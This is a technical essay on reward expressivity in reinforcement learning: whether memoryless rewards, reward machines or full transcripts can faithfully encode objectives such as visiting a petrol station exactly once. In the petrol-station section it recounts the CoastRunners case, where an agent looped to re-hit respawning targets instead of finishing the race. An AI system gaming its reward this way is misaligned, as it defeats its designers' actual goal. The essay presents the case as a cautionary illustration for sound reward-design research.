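# Do Long-Context Agents Escape the Limits of Memoryless Rewards?

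## What the impossibility results say, and why long context seems to answer them

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts, a scoring rule assigns a number called the reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the system to earn more reward in future. Developers use this method to train robots, game-playing programs and language models. In the standard form, the reward for a step depends only on the situation in which the system acted, the action it took and the situation that followed. Researchers call such a reward Markov, or memoryless, because it does not depend on anything that happened earlier. Since 2021, several groups have proved that memoryless rewards cannot accurately express some objectives, including kinds of requirement that engineers have long written for safety-critical systems.

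These results seem not to apply to language models. A model that writes a program or books a flight chooses each step from a transcript of everything so far. If the present situation includes the whole past, then a rule that depends only on the present situation seems able to take the whole past into account. Whether this argument succeeds depends on whether the memory is in the agent, the reward, or both.

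### Decision processes, policies and returns

The theorems all model the world as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a starting state and, for every state and action, the probability of each possible next state. For example, suppose a robot vacuum cleans a flat where a hall connects a kitchen and a bedroom. The state is the room the vacuum is in, and the actions are to stay or to drive through a door. Because doors stick, driving from the hall towards the kitchen might succeed nine times in ten and otherwise leave the vacuum in the hall. These probabilities depend on the current room and the chosen action, not on the route the vacuum took to get there. A reward function assigns a number to each step, such as one point for every step the vacuum spends in the kitchen.

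A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The most general kind maps everything that has happened so far to an action, or to probabilities over actions. A positional policy always takes the same action in the same state, whatever came before. For example, "From the hall, drive to the kitchen" is positional. "From the hall, drive to whichever room you did not visit last" depends on history, and no positional policy can reproduce the strict alternation that results, because the hall is the same state every time.

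A run may go on forever, so its rewards have to be combined into a single figure, the return. The discounted return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. The average return is the long-run reward per step. With γ = 0.9, a vacuum that stays in the kitchen from the start collects a discounted return of 10, while one that first idles in the hall for ten steps collects about 3.5. Both have an average return of one point per step, because a finite delay doesn't affect a long-run average.

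In a finite decision process with a memoryless reward, some positional policy is always optimal for both the discounted and the average return, so remembering the past never raises the best attainable score. *An Impossibility Result in Automata-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2022) builds on this textbook fact.

### From a safety requirement to a reward

Rewards are hard to write by hand. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) lists the need to encode behaviour manually, transition by transition, as a key shortcoming of reinforcement learning. A requirement such as "always avoid obstacles and reach these targets in this order" is more natural to state in logic, and an engineer can then check independently whether the finished policy meets it. Some methods compute a policy directly from a logical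 requirement, but they assume the transition probabilities are known. Learning algorithms don't need those probabilities, but they do need a reward, so researchers are interested in translating logical requirements into rewards.

The requirements are mostly omega-regular objectives, which are conditions on infinite runs that a finite automaton can check, such as "always avoid X" or "eventually stay in Y". A finite automaton is a machine that reads events one at a time and moves between finitely many internal states. In the usual method, as Alur and colleagues describe it, researchers turn the requirement into an automaton, run it alongside the decision process, attach rewards to the steps of the combined system, and apply an off-the-shelf learning algorithm to the result.

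A translation of this kind is faithful if every policy that is optimal for the reward is also best for the original objective. Alur and colleagues require this to hold for every possible set of transition probabilities, because the designer does not know which set is true. A faithful reward may prefer some of the best policies to others, but it must not make a worse policy optimal. A reward of zero everywhere fails because it makes every policy optimal.

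Discounting causes a separate problem that has little to do with memory. Alur and colleagues proved that no robust reduction exists from safety requirements to discounted rewards, where "robust" means that a nearly optimal policy for the reward is also nearly optimal for the requirement. A simple example suggests why. If a policy has a one-in-a-million chance of a violation at each step, a violation is certain over an endless run. Yet with a discount factor of 0.99, a one-point penalty for it lowers the expected return by only about 0.0001. With a larger penalty, the same problem arises for rarer violations.

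### What the theorems rule out

The reward hypothesis, the claim that any goal amounts to maximising an expected total of rewards, underlies the search for translations. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) examined this claim for memoryless (Markov) rewards in finite decision processes. They considered three ways a designer might state a task: as a set of acceptable policies, as a ranking of policies, or as a ranking of trajectories, which are finite sequences of states and actions. For each, they found tasks that no Markov reward captures. One example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is the agent's position. The four acceptable policies are always going left, always going right, always going up and always going down, and no Markov reward makes all four better than every other policy.

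Their smallest example has two states and two actions. The agent acts once in each state, and the task is to use each action exactly once. Let p and q be the rewards for actions 1 and 2 in the first state, and u and v those in the second, with any discount already included. The two acceptable trajectories earn p + v and q + u, and the two unacceptable ones earn p + u and q + v. Each pair adds up to p + q + u + v, so the acceptable trajectories cannot both earn more than the unacceptable ones. Abel and colleagues also tested randomly generated tasks. They drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, most with four states and three actions, and in nearly all the settings they tried, some of the sets had no matching reward.

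This result is weaker than it looks in one respect. Abel and colleagues require a reward function that captures the whole task by ranking every acceptable policy above every unacceptable one. A designer who doesn't mind which acceptable policy results could reward action 1 in the first state and action 2 in the second. The optimal policy would then be acceptable, so the translation would count as faithful in the sense above.

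*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (Le, Wagner and colleagues, 2024) shows that, for average reward, some omega-regular objectives have no faithful memoryless reward, even when the designer knows every transition probability. (LTL is linear temporal logic, a formal language built on operators such as "always" and "eventually".) The paper's example is a two-state decision process in which the objective is to visit a petrol station exactly once. The paper also shows that a faithful translation to average reward always exists if the rewards come from a reward machine, a finite automaton that reads events, keeps a small internal state and issues rewards that depend on that state.

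Hahn and colleagues studied a case in between, where the reward depends only on the state of an automaton. They used Rabin automata, which accept a run if, for at least one of several pairs of state sets, the run enters the first set only finitely often and the second infinitely often. An earlier method for reading rewards directly off such automata was incorrect, and Hahn and colleagues proved that for some Rabin automata no such method can work, under a broad class of returns that includes the discounted and the average. This is somewhat surprising, because an optimal policy here needs no memory beyond the current state of the environment and of the automaton. Rewards can be read off other types of automaton, one of which can represent every omega-regular objective, so the obstacle lies in what the automaton's states record rather than in the objective.

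The term "memoryless" can be confusing because papers use it differently. Le and colleagues apply it to both policies and rewards. Hahn and colleagues call a translation "memoryless" if the reward uses no memory beyond the automaton's.

### The transcript as the state

Most reinforcement-learning algorithms require a Markov reward, as Subramani, Williams and colleagues note in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, so the restriction is a standard one. In a question-and-answer appendix, Abel and colleagues agree that their negative results come from this restriction and that rewards based on history are sensible to consider. They set such rewards aside, leaving open whether the state space must also change to preserve the Markov property. They also worry in their introduction that the number of possible histories grows so quickly with length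 that a reward defined on them may be a poor target for learning.

The standard description of a language model changes the state space in this way. Papers on training such models, including *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) and *Hista and Numca* (2026), define the state as the prompt plus every token (a word or part of one) generated so far. Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States*, call this "history-as-state" and describe it as the prevailing practice, though they think it makes learning harder than necessary. Agents that use tools follow the same convention. Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents*, observe that such agents typically append each observation and action to a growing context, and they call the full history "sufficient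 by construction". They are referring to what the agent needs in order to act, not to the theorems about reward.

This formulation, however, leads easily to an argument that the theorems are moot. The transcript state is the whole sequence of prompts, outputs and tool results so far. It contains its own past, so two different pasts can never lead to the same state. Any rule that scores a step using earlier events therefore also scores it using the current state, so it is Markov by definition. Every reward on transcripts is then Markov, including all the rewards that the theorems seemed to forbid.

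In the grid example, a reward function on transcripts can reward only the moves that match the first recorded move. In the two-step task, it can reward action 2 after action 1 and action 1 after action 2. The sum that ruled out a solution no longer applies, because the state at the second step now depends on the first action. The distinction between positional and history-dependent policies also disappears, because a policy that assigns one action to each transcript can depend on the past in any way. The argument does not require infinitely many states, since with a fixed vocabulary and a maximum length, the number of possible transcripts is enormous but finite.

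This move has a respectable precedent. *Reward Machines* (2020) points out that rewards which are not Markov relative to the environment's states become Markov once the state also includes the machine's internal state. A reward machine has finitely many internal states, so it cannot keep an unbounded count of how often something has happened. A transcript can hold such a count until it reaches its maximum length. On this view, a language model's context is an extreme version of a reward machine's memory, and it is already built into the model.

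### Policy memory and reward memory

A long-context model already gives the agent policy memory, which is what the agent can use of the past when it chooses an action. The "moot" argument establishes only this. The theorems concern reward memory, or how much of the past the scoring rule can use when it assigns a reward.

Le and colleagues, Alur and colleagues, and Hahn and colleagues all define a policy as a function of the entire run so far, so their negative results already allow for agents that remember everything. The limits they identify are on the reward. Abel and colleagues instead define policies as maps from single states to actions, and giving their agents memory would change the task as they state it. But their ranking of trajectories involves no policy, so the two-step arithmetic holds for it however much the agent remembers.

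Suppose the owner of the flat wants the vacuum to alternate between kitchen and bedroom, and an app awards one point for each entry into either room. With a complete log of its travels, the vacuum can alternate, which no positional policy could do. But it can earn the same score by shuttling between the hall and the kitchen all day. The points will favour alternation only if the app also uses the log to award them.

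Even policy memory only gives a model access to its history, and the model may not use that history well. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) grants that a model conditioned on its full history formally has everything an ideal reasoner would need to act on the probabilities of the hidden facts given the evidence. But it argues that language models generally fall short of this ideal in practice, because they can respond differently to two histories that support exactly the same conclusions.

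The claim that every reward on transcripts is Markov still holds, but it is weaker than it sounds. It covers a rule that checks the entire record against a safety requirement, and also a rule that runs the tests on a finished program and ignores how the agent got there. Both are functions of the transcript, though the second discards most of it. Treating the transcript as the state makes a reward with memory possible, but a developer still has to write one.

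## Visiting a petrol station exactly once

Le and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car that should visit a petrol station exactly once, to save time or petrol. There are two states, a waiting place and the station. The car can stay at the waiting place or drive to the station, and from the station it can only drive back. Every action always succeeds and a run never ends, so runs differ only in how many round trips the car makes and when it makes them.

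A three-state automaton can check the requirement. It tracks whether the car has visited a petrol station zero times, once or more than once, and it accepts a run if the count reaches one and stays there.

The car can easily visit the station exactly once by driving there, either immediately or after a while, and then returning to wait forever. Its choice at the waiting place has to depend on whether it has already been to the station, and a positional policy can't use that information. Under a deterministic positional policy, the car either always waits and never visits, or always drives off and keeps visiting forever. Choosing at random doesn't help, because a car with any fixed nonzero probability, however small, of driving off at each opportunity will almost surely visit infinitely often.

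### Why no memoryless reward works

A memoryless reward for this process consists of three numbers: w for waiting one step, g for going to the station and h for heading back. Le and colleagues' negative result for average reward, their Proposition 4, holds because no choice of these numbers is faithful.

Suppose some choice of w, g and h were faithful. Some policy is optimal for that reward, and by assumption it visits the station exactly once. A car following this policy waits for a finite time, makes one round trip, and then waits forever. Its long-run average reward is w, because a finite number of steps does not affect the long-run average. But a car that never leaves the waiting place also averages w, so staying there is also optimal, even though it violates the requirement. This contradicts the assumption, so no choice of w, g and h is faithful.

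The proof allows policies to depend on the whole run so far, so it also covers a car with a perfect record of its travels. Such a car could visit the station exactly once, but the reward gives it no reason to prefer that to staying at home. By contrast, Subramani and colleagues mainly compare policies that depend only on the current state, and they report that many, but not all, of their findings carry over to history-dependent policies.

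### The discounted case by hand

Proposition 4 concerns the average return. The discounted case needs only a little algebra. Compare a car that makes a round trip with one that waits for the same two steps. The trip earns g + γh and the waiting earns w + γw, so the value of a round trip, relative to waiting, is

D = g + γh − (1 + γ)w.

After the two steps both cars are in the same place with the same options, so a trip that starts at step t changes the discounted return by γᵗD. The return of any run is therefore w/(1 − γ), the return from waiting forever, plus γᵗD for each trip.

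If D is positive, each trip raises the return and earlier trips raise it more, so the best policy is to leave at once and shuttle forever. If D is negative, each trip lowers the return and the best policy is never to go. If D is zero, trips don't change the return and every policy is optimal, including the two that fail. A single trip is never better than both no trips and endless trips.

For example, let γ be 0.9, and let the car receive a reward of 1 for driving to the station and 0 otherwise. One trip at the start gives a return of 1, while endless shuttling gives about 5.3. A designer might try to stop the shuttling by adding a penalty of 2 for the drive back. Then D is 1 − 1.8 = −0.8, and even the first trip isn't worth making. A penalty of about 1.11 makes D zero, and the car becomes indifferent.

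A shorter argument covers both kinds of return. With any memoryless reward, some positional policy is optimal, but no positional policy visits the station exactly once. So at least one optimal policy fails the requirement, whatever the three numbers are.

A positive D is a familiar fault in practice. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which players score by hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets. It never finished the race, yet it scored on average 20 percent more than human players. DeepMind (2020) uses the same boat to illustrate a problem with shaping rewards, the extra rewards designers add along the way to make a task easier to learn.

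A well-known remedy for such loops makes D zero. The designer assigns each state s a potential Φ(s) and adds a shaping reward of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for a move from s to s′. As Wiewiora (2003) explains, the agent then gets no net benefit from the shaping by going round a cycle of states. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced several known faults in shaping to rewards that lack this form. If the station has potential 1 and the waiting place has potential 0, the shaping reward is γ for the drive out, −1 for the drive back and 0 for waiting, so D is γ − γ = 0. The shaping then gives the agent no incentive to go round in circles, but also none to make the one trip that the owner wants.

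### A reward machine with three states

Le and colleagues solve the problem with a reward machine whose states count the visits as "none", "one" and "more than one". The machine starts in "none". A drive to the station moves it from "none" to "one", or from "one" to "more than one", where it stays. Other steps don't change its state. One suitable set of rewards gives one point for every step that ends with the machine in "one", and zero otherwise.

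A car that never visits the station averages 0. A car that visits once averages 1, however long it waits first, because it earns a point on all but finitely many steps. A car that visits twice or more averages 0, because it earns no points after the second visit. Every run averages either 0 or 1, so a policy's expected average return equals the probability that it visits the station exactly once. The reward is therefore faithful. It is also robust, since a policy whose score is within 0.01 of the best possible succeeds with probability within 0.01 of the best possible.

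Three states are enough, and under average reward they are necessary. According to *Reward Machines*, a machine with one state can express exactly the memoryless rewards, so Proposition 4 rules out one state. The following argument, which is not in the paper, rules out two. In a machine with two states, a round trip either leaves the state unchanged, always leads to the same state, or swaps the two states. In each case, three round trips have the same effect on the machine as one. A car that goes three times and then waits forever therefore earns the same average reward as a car that goes once and then waits forever, so the reward can't favour going once. Le and colleagues conjecture that, when the designer knows which transitions are possible, the smallest machine that works is as large as the objective's automaton. The petrol station fits that conjecture, since its automaton also has three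 states.

With discounting, two states are enough for this process. The machine can add one point for a trip while its record shows no visit, and subtract one point for any later trip. The best policy is then to go immediately and never return.

The three-state machine makes learning harder because many learning algorithms for average reward have guarantees only if the agent can get from any state to any other. Le and colleagues point out that the agent can't do that here, since nothing returns the machine from "more than one" to "one". They prove that an agent can still learn an optimal policy eventually, by solving a series of discounted problems with discount factors that approach 1, but they give no bound on how long this takes.

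### Whether a full record is always enough

The three-state machine also works with discounting on this process. With γ = 0.9, a car that goes immediately and then waits earns 10, a car that delays earns less, and a car that makes a second trip gives up all later reward. But this depends on knowing the transition probabilities. Alur and colleagues proved that if the designer must fix a discounted reward before learning them, even a reward that depends on the entire run can fail for a requirement as simple as reaching a goal.

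Their proof uses a choice between two routes, one that normally reaches the goal in a single step and one that leads to a place where the agent may get stuck for a while. If the agent would stay stuck forever, the reward must favour the direct route by some definite margin. The proof then changes the probabilities so that the agent eventually escapes to the goal, but only after a very long time on average. A discounted return depends almost entirely on the early steps, and these look nearly the same as before, so the reward still favours the direct route, even if that route has a small chance of ending in disaster and the slow route is now certain to succeed.

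Suppose a car earns one point per step from the moment it reaches a station, with γ = 0.99. A direct road gets it there on the first step 99 times in 100 and otherwise ends in a ditch. On a slow road, the car has a one-in-a-thousand chance of arriving at each step, so it will eventually arrive. The direct road has an expected return of 99 and the slow road about 9, but the slow road better meets the requirement. A full record of the car's history can't correct this, because the problem is that the return gives early steps more weight than late ones.

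### Memory in the agent, the reward, or both

The car and its reward can each have memory or lack it, which gives four combinations.

| | Memoryless reward | Reward from the three-state machine |
|---|---|---|
| Agent without memory | Fails: the agent cannot visit exactly once, and the reward would not favour it | Fails: the reward favours exactly one visit, but the agent cannot manage it |
| Agent with memory | Fails: the agent can visit exactly once, but the reward does not single this out | Succeeds |

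A long-context agent with a memoryless reward is in the bottom-left cell. It has everything it needs to do the task, but Proposition 4 shows that an optimal policy for its reward may still ignore the requirement.

The top-right cell shows the opposite failure, in which the machine keeps perfect count but the car chooses its action from its location alone. Under average reward, every such policy scores 0, including the random ones, so there is no reason to prefer any of them. Under discounting with γ = 0.9, the car's best policy is to drive off with a probability of about 0.14 whenever it is at the waiting place. This policy has an expected return of about 3.1, against 10 for a car with memory. The car earns its points between the first visit and the second, and it will almost surely make that second visit. So a reward that is faithful for agents with memory can lead an agent without memory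 to break the requirement.

Abel and colleagues left open whether the state space must also change when rewards depend on history. The agent's state space must change, at least in this example. *Reward Machines* recommends that the agent choose actions based on the current states of both the machine and the environment. A positional policy on this pair of states can then be optimal. Hahn, Perez and colleagues note in *Omega-Regular Decision Processes* (2023) that such a policy amounts to a finite-memory policy on the original process.

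The agent needs less memory here than the reward does under the average return. The agent only has to remember whether it has visited the station, which takes one bit. The reward machine must also distinguish one visit from several, because it scores cars that break the rule as well as cars that keep it.

*Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) considers a harder objective, in which an agent must return to one state infinitely often but earns its reward only in another. A policy can bring its average reward arbitrarily close to 1 by staying away longer between visits, but no policy with finite memory reaches 1 while still meeting the requirement.

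### When the reward depends only on the last k steps

Designers could try to avoid both a full record and a purpose-built machine by letting the reward depend on a window of the current step and the k steps before it. With k = 0, this is an ordinary memoryless reward. The window limits only the reward's memory, so the agent still has its whole history. Le and colleagues do not treat this case, so the derivations below extend their proof to it.

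Under average reward, the proof of Proposition 4 extends to a window of any length k. Suppose a car visits the petrol station once, returns and then waits. Once k steps have passed since its return, its window contains only waiting, so each later step earns a fixed amount c. A car that has never left also earns c per step after the first k steps, because its window contains only waiting too. The two cars therefore have the same average reward, and the proof works with c in place of w. Letting the reward also depend on time wouldn't help, because from some point on the two cars would still earn the same amount as each other at every step.

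With discounting, a natural rule is to give the car one point for a trip to the station but penalise it heavily if it also set out for the station during the previous k steps. The car does best by going at once and then again every k + 1 steps, forever, when the last trip has dropped out of the window. Its return is 1/(1 − γᵏ⁺¹), compared with 1 for a single visit. With γ = 0.99, that return is about 1.57 for k = 100 and about 1.00004 for k = 1,000. In the second case, the incentive to go again is so small that a learning algorithm might well miss it. A window much longer than the period over which discounted rewards matter could therefore produce a single visit in practice, but would not guarantee it.

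The CoastRunners agent exploited a similar gap. Targets in the game reappear some time after a boat hits them, and OpenAI reports that the agent timed its circles to hit them just as they came back. The game's score had no explicit window, but hitting a target that had reappeared earned points again, as if the boat had never touched it.

A cleverer rule with the same window would also fail, provided that the window contains the same thing at the start of a run as after a long wait. After one visit and k more steps of waiting, the window is the same as at the start, so the car faces the same choices with the same rewards. If waiting forever is optimal at that point, it was also optimal at the start, so never visiting the station is optimal too, which is the same contradiction as before.

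There is a way round this if the reward can depend on whether a run has just started. The designer can reward a trip that begins on the first step and penalise every later one. With discounting, the car will then go exactly once, because the designer has fixed the time of the visit in advance and the reward does not have to depend on past visits. This does not work under average reward, since a single reward at the start has no effect on the average.

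Whether the reward's memory keeps the relevant fact matters more than how much information it holds. A window of a million steps can hold far more than a three-state machine, which stores less than two bits. But the machine records whether there have been zero, one, or more than one visits for as long as the run lasts. A full transcript also keeps this information, so a reward that checks the entire transcript for visits to the station can do everything the machine does. A fixed window loses the count once a visit falls outside it. If every run ends within k steps, a k-step window contains the full history and keeps the count.

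## Settling on one of two options forever

A second visit to the petrol station breaks the rule at a definite moment, and any complete record of the trip shows it. Some requirements can't be broken at a definite moment. Suppose a robot vacuum picks one of two charging docks, a or b, every night. It may switch docks any number of times at first, but from some night on it must use the same dock, either one, forever. A run is an endless sequence of a's and b's, and it satisfies the requirement if only one letter occurs infinitely often. This objective is the first example in the impossibility paper by Hahn and colleagues.

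The agent needs no memory here, because "always use dock a" is a positional policy that satisfies the requirement. Any difficulty must therefore come from the reward.

### A reward that depends only on the latest choice

The automaton in the example has two states, A and B, and moves to the state that matches the latest choice. Its Rabin condition has two pairs. One requires visiting A infinitely often and B only finitely often, and the other requires the reverse, so the automaton accepts exactly the runs that settle on one dock.

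The automaton runs alongside the environment. Each state of the combined system, called the product, pairs an automaton state with an environment state. In a translation that is memoryless in Hahn and colleagues' sense, the reward has no memory beyond the automaton's, though the designer may tune fixed parameters to the environment. For the docks, such a reward consists of two numbers, x for a night in state A and y for a night in state B.

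An argument that is not in the paper shows that no choice of x and y is always faithful. Suppose a coin toss sends the vacuum permanently to one of two houses. In the first house, it must choose at the start between using dock b forever and alternating a, b, a, b. In the second, the choice is between using dock a forever and alternating b, a, b, a. If x is at least y, alternating in the first house gives at least as much reward every night as dock b does, so some optimal policy never settles on one dock there. If y is at least x, the same happens in the second house.

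This holds for both discounted and average returns, however much the agent remembers. It also holds if the designer knows everything about the environment, because no pair of numbers works there.

### The closure condition

The paper's theorem is more general and concerns the set of automaton states that a run visits infinitely often. For the docks, this set can be {A}, {B} or {A, B}. The automaton accepts in the first two cases and rejects in the third.

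Hahn and colleagues' Theorem 3 states that a deterministic automaton has a memoryless translation to a "convex" return only if its accepting sets and its rejecting sets are both closed under union. This means that if some run can visit the union of several accepting sets infinitely often, that union must also be accepting, and likewise for rejecting sets. The docks example does not meet this condition, because {A} and {B} are accepting but {A, B} is not. The rejecting sets of a Rabin automaton are always closed under union, but the accepting sets need not be.

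The proof uses an environment in which the agent can produce any sequence of letters. "Always a" and "always b" both satisfy the objective with certainty, so under a correct reward both should be nearly optimal. The paper calls a return convex if choosing at random between optimal policies at every step is also optimal. It concludes that tossing a coin every night must also be nearly optimal, and so must satisfy the objective. But a vacuum that does this uses both docks forever, which is a contradiction.

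The paper also explains the obstacle through the opposite objective, here to keep using both docks. Its definition requires a translation to be more than faithful, since the reward must rank policies as the objective does, up to a small error. The negative of such a reward would express the opposite objective, and some positional policy on the product would be optimal for that negated reward. A translation can therefore exist only if the objective and its opposite both have optimal positional policies, but the opposite of a Rabin condition sometimes requires memory.

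With the two-state automaton, a positional policy can keep using both docks by choosing the one that doesn't match the automaton's state. But Hahn and colleagues note that the same objective has a Rabin automaton with only one state, if acceptance depends on transitions instead of states. When both docks are available every night, a positional policy on the product with this one-state automaton uses the same dock every night, so it can't satisfy the opposite objective.

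### A third state restores the translation

Hahn and colleagues give a larger automaton for the same objective that does have a memoryless translation. It has three states and a parity condition, which assigns a number to each state. In their version, the automaton accepts a run if the highest number that occurs infinitely often is odd.

One automaton that fits their description has a neutral state with the number 2, and states "a" and "b" with the number 1. From the neutral state, each choice leads to the state of the same name. Repeating the choice keeps the automaton there, and changing it leads back to the neutral state. A vacuum that settles visits the neutral state only finitely often, and one that never settles keeps returning to it. The union of {"a"} and {"b"} is no longer a problem, because a run that visits both states infinitely often must also visit the neutral state infinitely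 often.

The paper cites an earlier translation from parity automata to a score that adds up rewards until a chance event ends the scoring. In a simple version for the docks, each night in "a" or "b" has a 0.00001 probability of ending the scoring and giving the vacuum one point. Each night in the neutral state has a 0.01 probability of ending the scoring with no point. Starting from the neutral state, a vacuum that always uses dock a has an expected score of 0.99. One that alternates every night has an expected score of about 0.001, because the scoring almost always ends in the neutral state.

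These probabilities suit some environments and not others. A vacuum that changes docks once every million nights would also score about 0.99, since the scoring would almost certainly end during its first long stay. To distinguish this vacuum from one that settles, the designer would have to make the smaller probability much smaller. Every finite environment has a pair of probabilities that works, but which pair works depends on facts that a designer usually doesn't know. The number of extra states can also be large, since converting a Rabin automaton to a parity automaton can increase its size by a factorial factor.

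### Average reward is not convex

Theorem 3 applies only to convex returns, and Hahn and colleagues state that discounted and average returns are both convex. This claim is easy to check with the docks. Suppose the reward is 1 for repeating the previous night's choice and 0 for switching, and both docks are available every night. The table gives the returns for a vacuum that last used dock a.

| Policy | Settles? | Average return | Discounted return (γ = 0.9) |
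|---|---|---|---|
| Always a | Yes | 1 | 10 |
| Always b | Yes | 1 | 9 |
| Toss a fair coin every night | No | 0.5 | 5 |
| Switch after 10, 100, 1,000, … nights | No | 1 | 9.65 |

"Always a" and "always b" are both optimal for the average return, whichever dock the vacuum used last. Mixing them evenly gives the coin toss, which repeats the previous choice only half the time and earns 0.5. Average reward is therefore not convex in the paper's sense, and the claim is wrong. The claim is right for discounted returns. The counterexample fails there because "always b" loses the first night's point if the vacuum last used dock a, so it isn't optimal in that case.

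The proof of Theorem 3 therefore no longer covers average reward. It also has a problem with discounting, because it mixes nearly optimal policies, while convexity applies only to exactly optimal ones. In the three-state example, "always a" and "always b" each score at least 0.99 from every state, but tossing a coin between a and b every night scores about 0.002.

The paper describes a reward that depends on the automaton's state, but its formal definition lets the reward depend on a transition, including the states before and after. In the two-state automaton, a transition shows whether the vacuum has switched. A designer could therefore end the scoring with probability 0.01 after a switch and 0.00001 after a repeat, and the translation would work without a third state. Read literally, Theorem 3 rules this out, so it is false for its first example.

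The paper's main conclusion still holds, though. In the one-state automaton, a transition records only the current choice, and the argument with the two houses rules out every reward based only on that choice, under both returns. Ending the scoring at random doesn't help, because alternating then scores somewhere between "always a" and "always b". So some Rabin automata have no memoryless translation, and proving this requires no assumption about convexity. A natural repair is to apply the closure condition to sets of transitions instead of sets of states, which gives the right answer for both automata.

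### Switching less and less often

The last row of the table shows a more direct failure. A vacuum that switches after 10, 100, 1,000 nights and so on never settles, but it switches only five times in the first million nights. Its average reward over those nights is 0.999995, and its long-run average is exactly 1. This policy maximizes the average return but is certain to violate the objective, so the reward is not faithful. A larger fixed penalty for switching doesn't help, because it is spread over longer and longer intervals, so its long-run average is still zero.

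This failure requires an agent with unbounded memory. A finite-memory policy that keeps switching must do so with some positive long-run frequency, so it earns less than 1. Every optimal finite-memory policy therefore settles, and the reward is faithful if the designer considers only finite-memory policies. The reward stops being faithful when the agent can count without limit, and counting the nights is enough. If the agent switches with probability 1/t on night t, it will almost surely switch infinitely often, but only about 14 times on average in the first million nights.

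A transcript of limited length gives an agent only finite memory, so the agent cannot keep switching at ever-longer intervals. This limit offers little protection, though, because a 20-bit counter is enough to switch once every million nights, and an agent that does so forever earns 0.999999 per night. A learning algorithm is unlikely to distinguish that from 1.

In the petrol station example, giving the agent more memory made success possible but didn't make the reward favour it. When the task is to settle on one of two options forever, more memory makes things worse, because it adds policies that maximise the reward but fail at the task.

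Discounting removes this failure, since every switch then lowers the return and the only optimal policy is never to switch. But even with γ = 0.99, a switch after 1,000 nights barely lowers the return, so nearly optimal policies can still violate the objective.

### Rewards that read only the choices

A designer could give the reward more memory while still letting it depend only on the sequence of choices. Alur and colleagues studied reward machines of this kind, which read labels such as "a" and "b" and ignore the environment's other details. They proved that no such machine works with average reward in every environment when the requirement is that an event b happen infinitely often. Their proof constructs a run in which b happens so rarely that it earns almost the same reward as a run in which b never happens again. The machine then ranks this run below a less reliable way of making b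 happen often.

A similar argument applies to the docks. Suppose one route lets the vacuum settle on a dock with probability 0.9 and otherwise forces it to switch every night. Another route forces it to switch every hundredth night forever. The first route is better for the objective, since the second always fails. But if the reward is 1 for repeating a dock and 0 for switching, the first route earns 0.9 per night on average and the second earns 0.99. Adding a penalty for switching widens the gap, because the first route leads to far more switches on average.

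The same approach works against any finite machine that reads only the choices. Such a machine must give less reward for some pattern of endless switching than for settling. If switches are rare enough, a run that never settles earns almost as much reward as one that does, and therefore more than a route that risks the low-reward pattern. This failure doesn't depend on the agent's memory, whereas the policy with ever-longer intervals does.

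### No finite record settles the question

With the petrol station, a reward that checked the full transcript could do everything the reward machine did. For the docks, the full transcript never contains the answer. A vacuum that has used dock a for a million nights may switch tomorrow and keep switching. One that has switched every night for a million nights may settle tomorrow. Whatever has happened so far, the run can still satisfy the objective or violate it, so a grader with a perfect record could never give a final verdict. (If the run has a known last step, the designer can judge the finished record, but then the objective is a different one.)

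The agent therefore has to receive rewards along the way, and these must add up to the right answer only in the limit. Le and colleagues proved in their Theorem 12 that a reward machine can do this under average reward for every omega-regular objective. Their translation avoids the obstacle that Alur and colleagues found because the machine reads the environment's transitions and is built for a particular set of states and actions. The designer doesn't need to know the transition probabilities.

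The construction looks for sets of product states, with one prescribed action in each state. An agent that follows these actions must stay in the set forever, keep visiting every state in it, and satisfy the objective by doing so. The docks example has two such sets, state A with the action "use dock a" and state B with the action "use dock b".

If the designer knows which transitions are possible, the machine gives one point per step while the agent is in one of these sets. Once the agent departs from the prescribed action, the machine never gives another point. Sparse switching then earns nothing in the long run, because a single switch loses the agent all later points instead of just one.

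In general, the designer doesn't know which transitions are possible, so the machine records those that occur during the run and computes the sets from that record. If the agent departs from the prescribed action, it stops receiving reward, but a transition not yet on record makes it eligible again. Eligibility has to be restored because a new transition can show that a set the machine was using is not safe to stay in, or that a better one exists. There are only finitely many transitions, so the agent can regain eligibility only finitely often. The two-state automaton for the docks has four transitions, since the vacuum can repeat or switch from either state. Once all four have occurred, the next switch ends the reward permanently.

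Two facts make the translation faithful. First, no policy has an average reward higher than its probability of satisfying the objective. A machine with an incomplete list of transitions could reward an agent for staying in a set that isn't safe, but an agent that keeps visiting the set will almost surely encounter the missing transition. Second, for every policy there is another whose average reward is at least as high as the first policy's probability of success. The best possible average reward therefore equals the best possible probability of success, and any policy that attains the best average reward also attains the best probability. Le and colleagues prove this for all policies, however much they remember, so a policy can't exploit the translation by using ever-longer intervals. The machine may give no reward to a vacuum that settles only after many switches, which faithfulness allows.

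The general machine can be very large because it needs a separate state for every possible list of transitions. Four transitions give 16 lists, and 100 transitions give about 10³⁰. If the designer knows in advance which transitions are possible, the machine for the docks needs only three states: A, B and one for after the first departure.

### Learning only in the limit

Even when a faithful reward identifies the best policies, an agent still has to find one. Alur and colleagues asked whether a learning algorithm could guarantee a limit on how often it proposes a policy that is far from optimal. The limit could depend on the size of the environment and the objective, and on the accuracy and confidence that the designer wants, but not on the unknown transition probabilities. Such algorithms exist for discounted rewards, but they proved that none exists for safety requirements, even ones as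 simple as "always stay in a safe state".

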